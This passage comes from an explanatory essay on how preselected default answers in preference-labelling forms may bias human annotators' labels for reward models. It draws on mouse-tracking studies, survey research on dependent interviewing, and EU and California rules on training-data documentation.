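- the version of each response that the earlier answer referred to, and the version now on the screen
- the side on which each response appeared
- every change to the answer, including any that the annotator later undid
- the parts of the text that the annotator viewed, in what order and for how long
- an anonymous identifier for the annotator and the item's place in the session.

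The version numbers may be the most valuable, because they identify labels that could be stale. A label could be stale if the annotator kept the default and either response had changed since the earlier verdict.

De Langis and colleagues demonstrated how to record reading. They took 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data and had three people judge each. The text was blurred except where the mouse pointed, so the position of the mouse approximated what a person was reading. From these traces, the researchers calculated five kinds of measure:

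| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Re-reading | Whether the annotator returned to the prompt or to either response |
| Loops | Whether the annotator went back and forth between the responses |
| Path length | How many times the annotator moved between sections |
| Reading time | Milliseconds per word spent on the responses |
| Word coverage | The share of words the annotator stopped on |

Annotators re-read something in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. They also skipped more words in the rejected response, mostly towards the end.

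Because of these habits, a default could do more than save annotators a click. If they mainly re-read the response they expect to choose, a form that opens with A selected might lead them to re-read A and leave B unfinished. A developer could test this by preselecting a response at random and comparing how much annotators read of the preselected response and the other one.

Response time is weak evidence by itself. In this study, annotators who disagreed with each other read more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Annotators may be slow because the pair is hard or they are distracted, and fast because they are careless or a response is obviously bad. Word coverage was almost the same whether annotators agreed or disagreed (57% and 58%), so skimming doesn't necessarily produce bad labels.

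Extreme cases are more informative. De Langis and colleagues dropped the 1.9% of trials in which people had read less than a tenth of the words. If an annotator reads that little and submits an untouched default, it is reasonable to assume that the default decided the label. However, someone who reads every word can still be drawn towards the preselected answer.

Mouse tracking also changes the task. Of the 20 pilot participants who mentioned it, seven complained, mainly that it slowed them down, and eight liked it, some because it helped them concentrate. People who have to uncover text a few words at a time may notice changes they would miss on an ordinary screen, so tracking a sample of the work makes more sense than tracking all of it. Detailed behavioural records can also be used to identify people, which is a reason to restrict access to the records.

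### Borrowing from an audit of annotators' state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk designed an audit framework to test whether stress changes what annotators prefer. Checks based on agreement would miss a change that many annotators shared, and they would also miss the effect of a default that everyone sees. But a developer can switch a default on and off, which is much harder to do with stress.

One can treat the labels in a dataset as an average over the different states annotators were in. The same description fits carried answers if the state is the answer already selected when the form opens, if any. Suppose annotators choose B on 70% of empty forms, 80% of forms that open with B and 40% of forms that open with A. If there are equal numbers of each, B gets about 63% of the labels. That average doesn't match the rate in any of the three conditions, and nobody can separate them later unless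 the dataset records which form produced each label.

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets usually contain the prompt, the responses and the label, and often a timestamp. They include annotator identifiers less reliably. They usually don't record what else the annotator had seen, how long they had been working or whether they had taken breaks, and they often don't record how the system assigned tasks. Several of these missing details would also help an audit of defaults, since tired annotators may be more likely to leave a carried answer unchanged.

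The framework sets out five predictions in advance, with minimum effect sizes, and identifies those that outsiders can't test without a company's private data. An audit of defaults could do the same. Before seeing results, a team might decide to remove the default if it moves more than 2% of labels or if annotators correct fewer than 80% of planted errors. Without such limits, the team may be tempted to call any result acceptable when the default saves money.

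The proposed test on public models is less useful here. It looks for a particular emotional style in the models' responses, on the theory that stressed annotators might reward it. Carried answers don't favour any particular style, because they repeat whatever the earlier verdict was. Someone with access only to the finished model probably can't detect them.

### Comparing designs

The table compares four ways to handle an earlier answer. Its entries are inferences from survey and annotation research, since no study has compared these designs for preference labels.

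| Design | Cost | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Empty form | A full judgment every time | Random noise and spurious change |
| Answer first, then see the earlier answer if it differs | A full judgment, plus a second look at some items | Mistakes that the annotator makes both times |
| Default, with equal work to keep or change it | Little time saved, and a more complicated form | Anchoring and changes that nobody notices |
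| Default for stable facts, empty field for the preference | Saves time on the facts only | Old mistakes in the facts, and noise in the preference |

The second design follows reactive dependent interviewing. Its main advantage is that annotators first answer on a blank form, and the developer can keep that answer even if they later revise it. In the British experiment described by Jäckle, researchers randomly assigned people to get no reminder, a reminder before answering, or a check afterwards. For questions about sources of income, people who were checked afterwards gave much the same first answers as people who got no reminder. Official records showed that reminders and checks reduced the failure to report benefits by similar amounts.

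The checks worked less well for other questions. Recorded change in the details of people's current jobs had been implausibly high, and only reminders given before the answer significantly reduced it. For earnings, the program queried any change of more than 10%, which meant asking 59% of people to confirm their answer, and all but one did. Jäckle suggests setting such limits according to how much answers vary.

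In preference labelling, the number of checks would depend on how noisy fresh answers are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators reversed themselves on 32% of repeated comparisons. At that rate, if a judgment takes three minutes and checking a reversal takes one, the checks would add about 11% to the working time. A developer could reduce this by checking only reversals of strong preferences.

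If the developer checks only answers that differ from the earlier ones, annotators may learn that repeating their old answer avoids an extra question, and then try to remember it. Occasionally checking matching answers too reduces this incentive.

The third design comes from a Dutch survey of household finances. Repeat participants had complained about entering the same bank accounts every year, and the data showed an implausible amount of change. Hoogendoorn's *A Questionnaire Design for Dependent Interviewing* describes the form the survey introduced in 2000, which listed the previous year's accounts and assumed by default that people still had them. People who accepted the default had to check each account's details and enter a new balance. They could avoid those questions only by changing the default.

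After the redesign, 92% of the checking accounts that people reported in one year appeared again the next, up from 64%. Bank experts found the new figures much more plausible, although they thought 92% was still too low. The share of accounts with exactly the same balance as the year before also rose, from 3% to 16% for checking accounts and from 10% to 32% for deposit accounts.

None of the shares of unchanged values came close to 100%, so Hoogendoorn concludes that the design discouraged people from claiming that nothing had changed. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison was between different years and no group received an ordinary default that was easy to accept. Some of the additional unchanged balances could be old figures people repeated without checking.

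The new form saved little time. The median repeat participant finished the questionnaire in 896 seconds, compared with 982 for new participants, but spent longer on checking accounts. The two groups rated the questionnaire almost equally easy. Hoogendoorn thinks the redesign was still worthwhile because it cost about €25,000 and losing an experienced participant cost about €500, so preventing 50 people from leaving would have paid for it.

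An annotation form could apply the same principle by asking for a short reason both when the annotator keeps the old verdict and when they change it. Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong figures when correcting them took extra work, and asking for a reason either way removes that incentive. It doesn't help annotators who fail to notice a change, and it loses most of the time a default is supposed to save.

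The last design uses defaults where they work best, on labels that stay the same when a developer replaces a response, such as the prompt's language or subject. The form carries these labels forward and leaves the preference empty. The British experiment suggests how much work this might save. When interviewers reminded people of their previous job and skipped the questions if nothing had changed, the number of job descriptions that needed coding fell by two-thirds.

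For collecting preferences, an empty form or the answer-first design seems safer until a developer has run the randomised test. A default is easiest to justify when the edit is trivial and the annotator judged carefully the first time. The form should still clear the answer automatically if either response changes substantially.

### What the law requires developers to record

No rule in force in late 2026 appears to require developers to record which answer a form opened with, or whether an annotator changed it. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage their training data properly. Their practices must cover annotation and labelling, assumptions about what the data measure, and checks for harmful biases. A separate annex requires their technical documentation to describe labelling procedures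 where relevant.

The Act doesn't explicitly require a provider to disclose a default, but the provider could hardly describe its labelling procedure fully without mentioning one. Article 10 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whichever dates apply, Article 10 usually wouldn't cover a reward model for a general chatbot, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system.

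Since August 2025, the Act has separately required providers of general-purpose models to document how they obtained, selected and curated their training data, and to give this documentation to regulators on request. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the types of labels it contains. A company could comply by stating that it used human preference labels, without describing the form annotators filled in.
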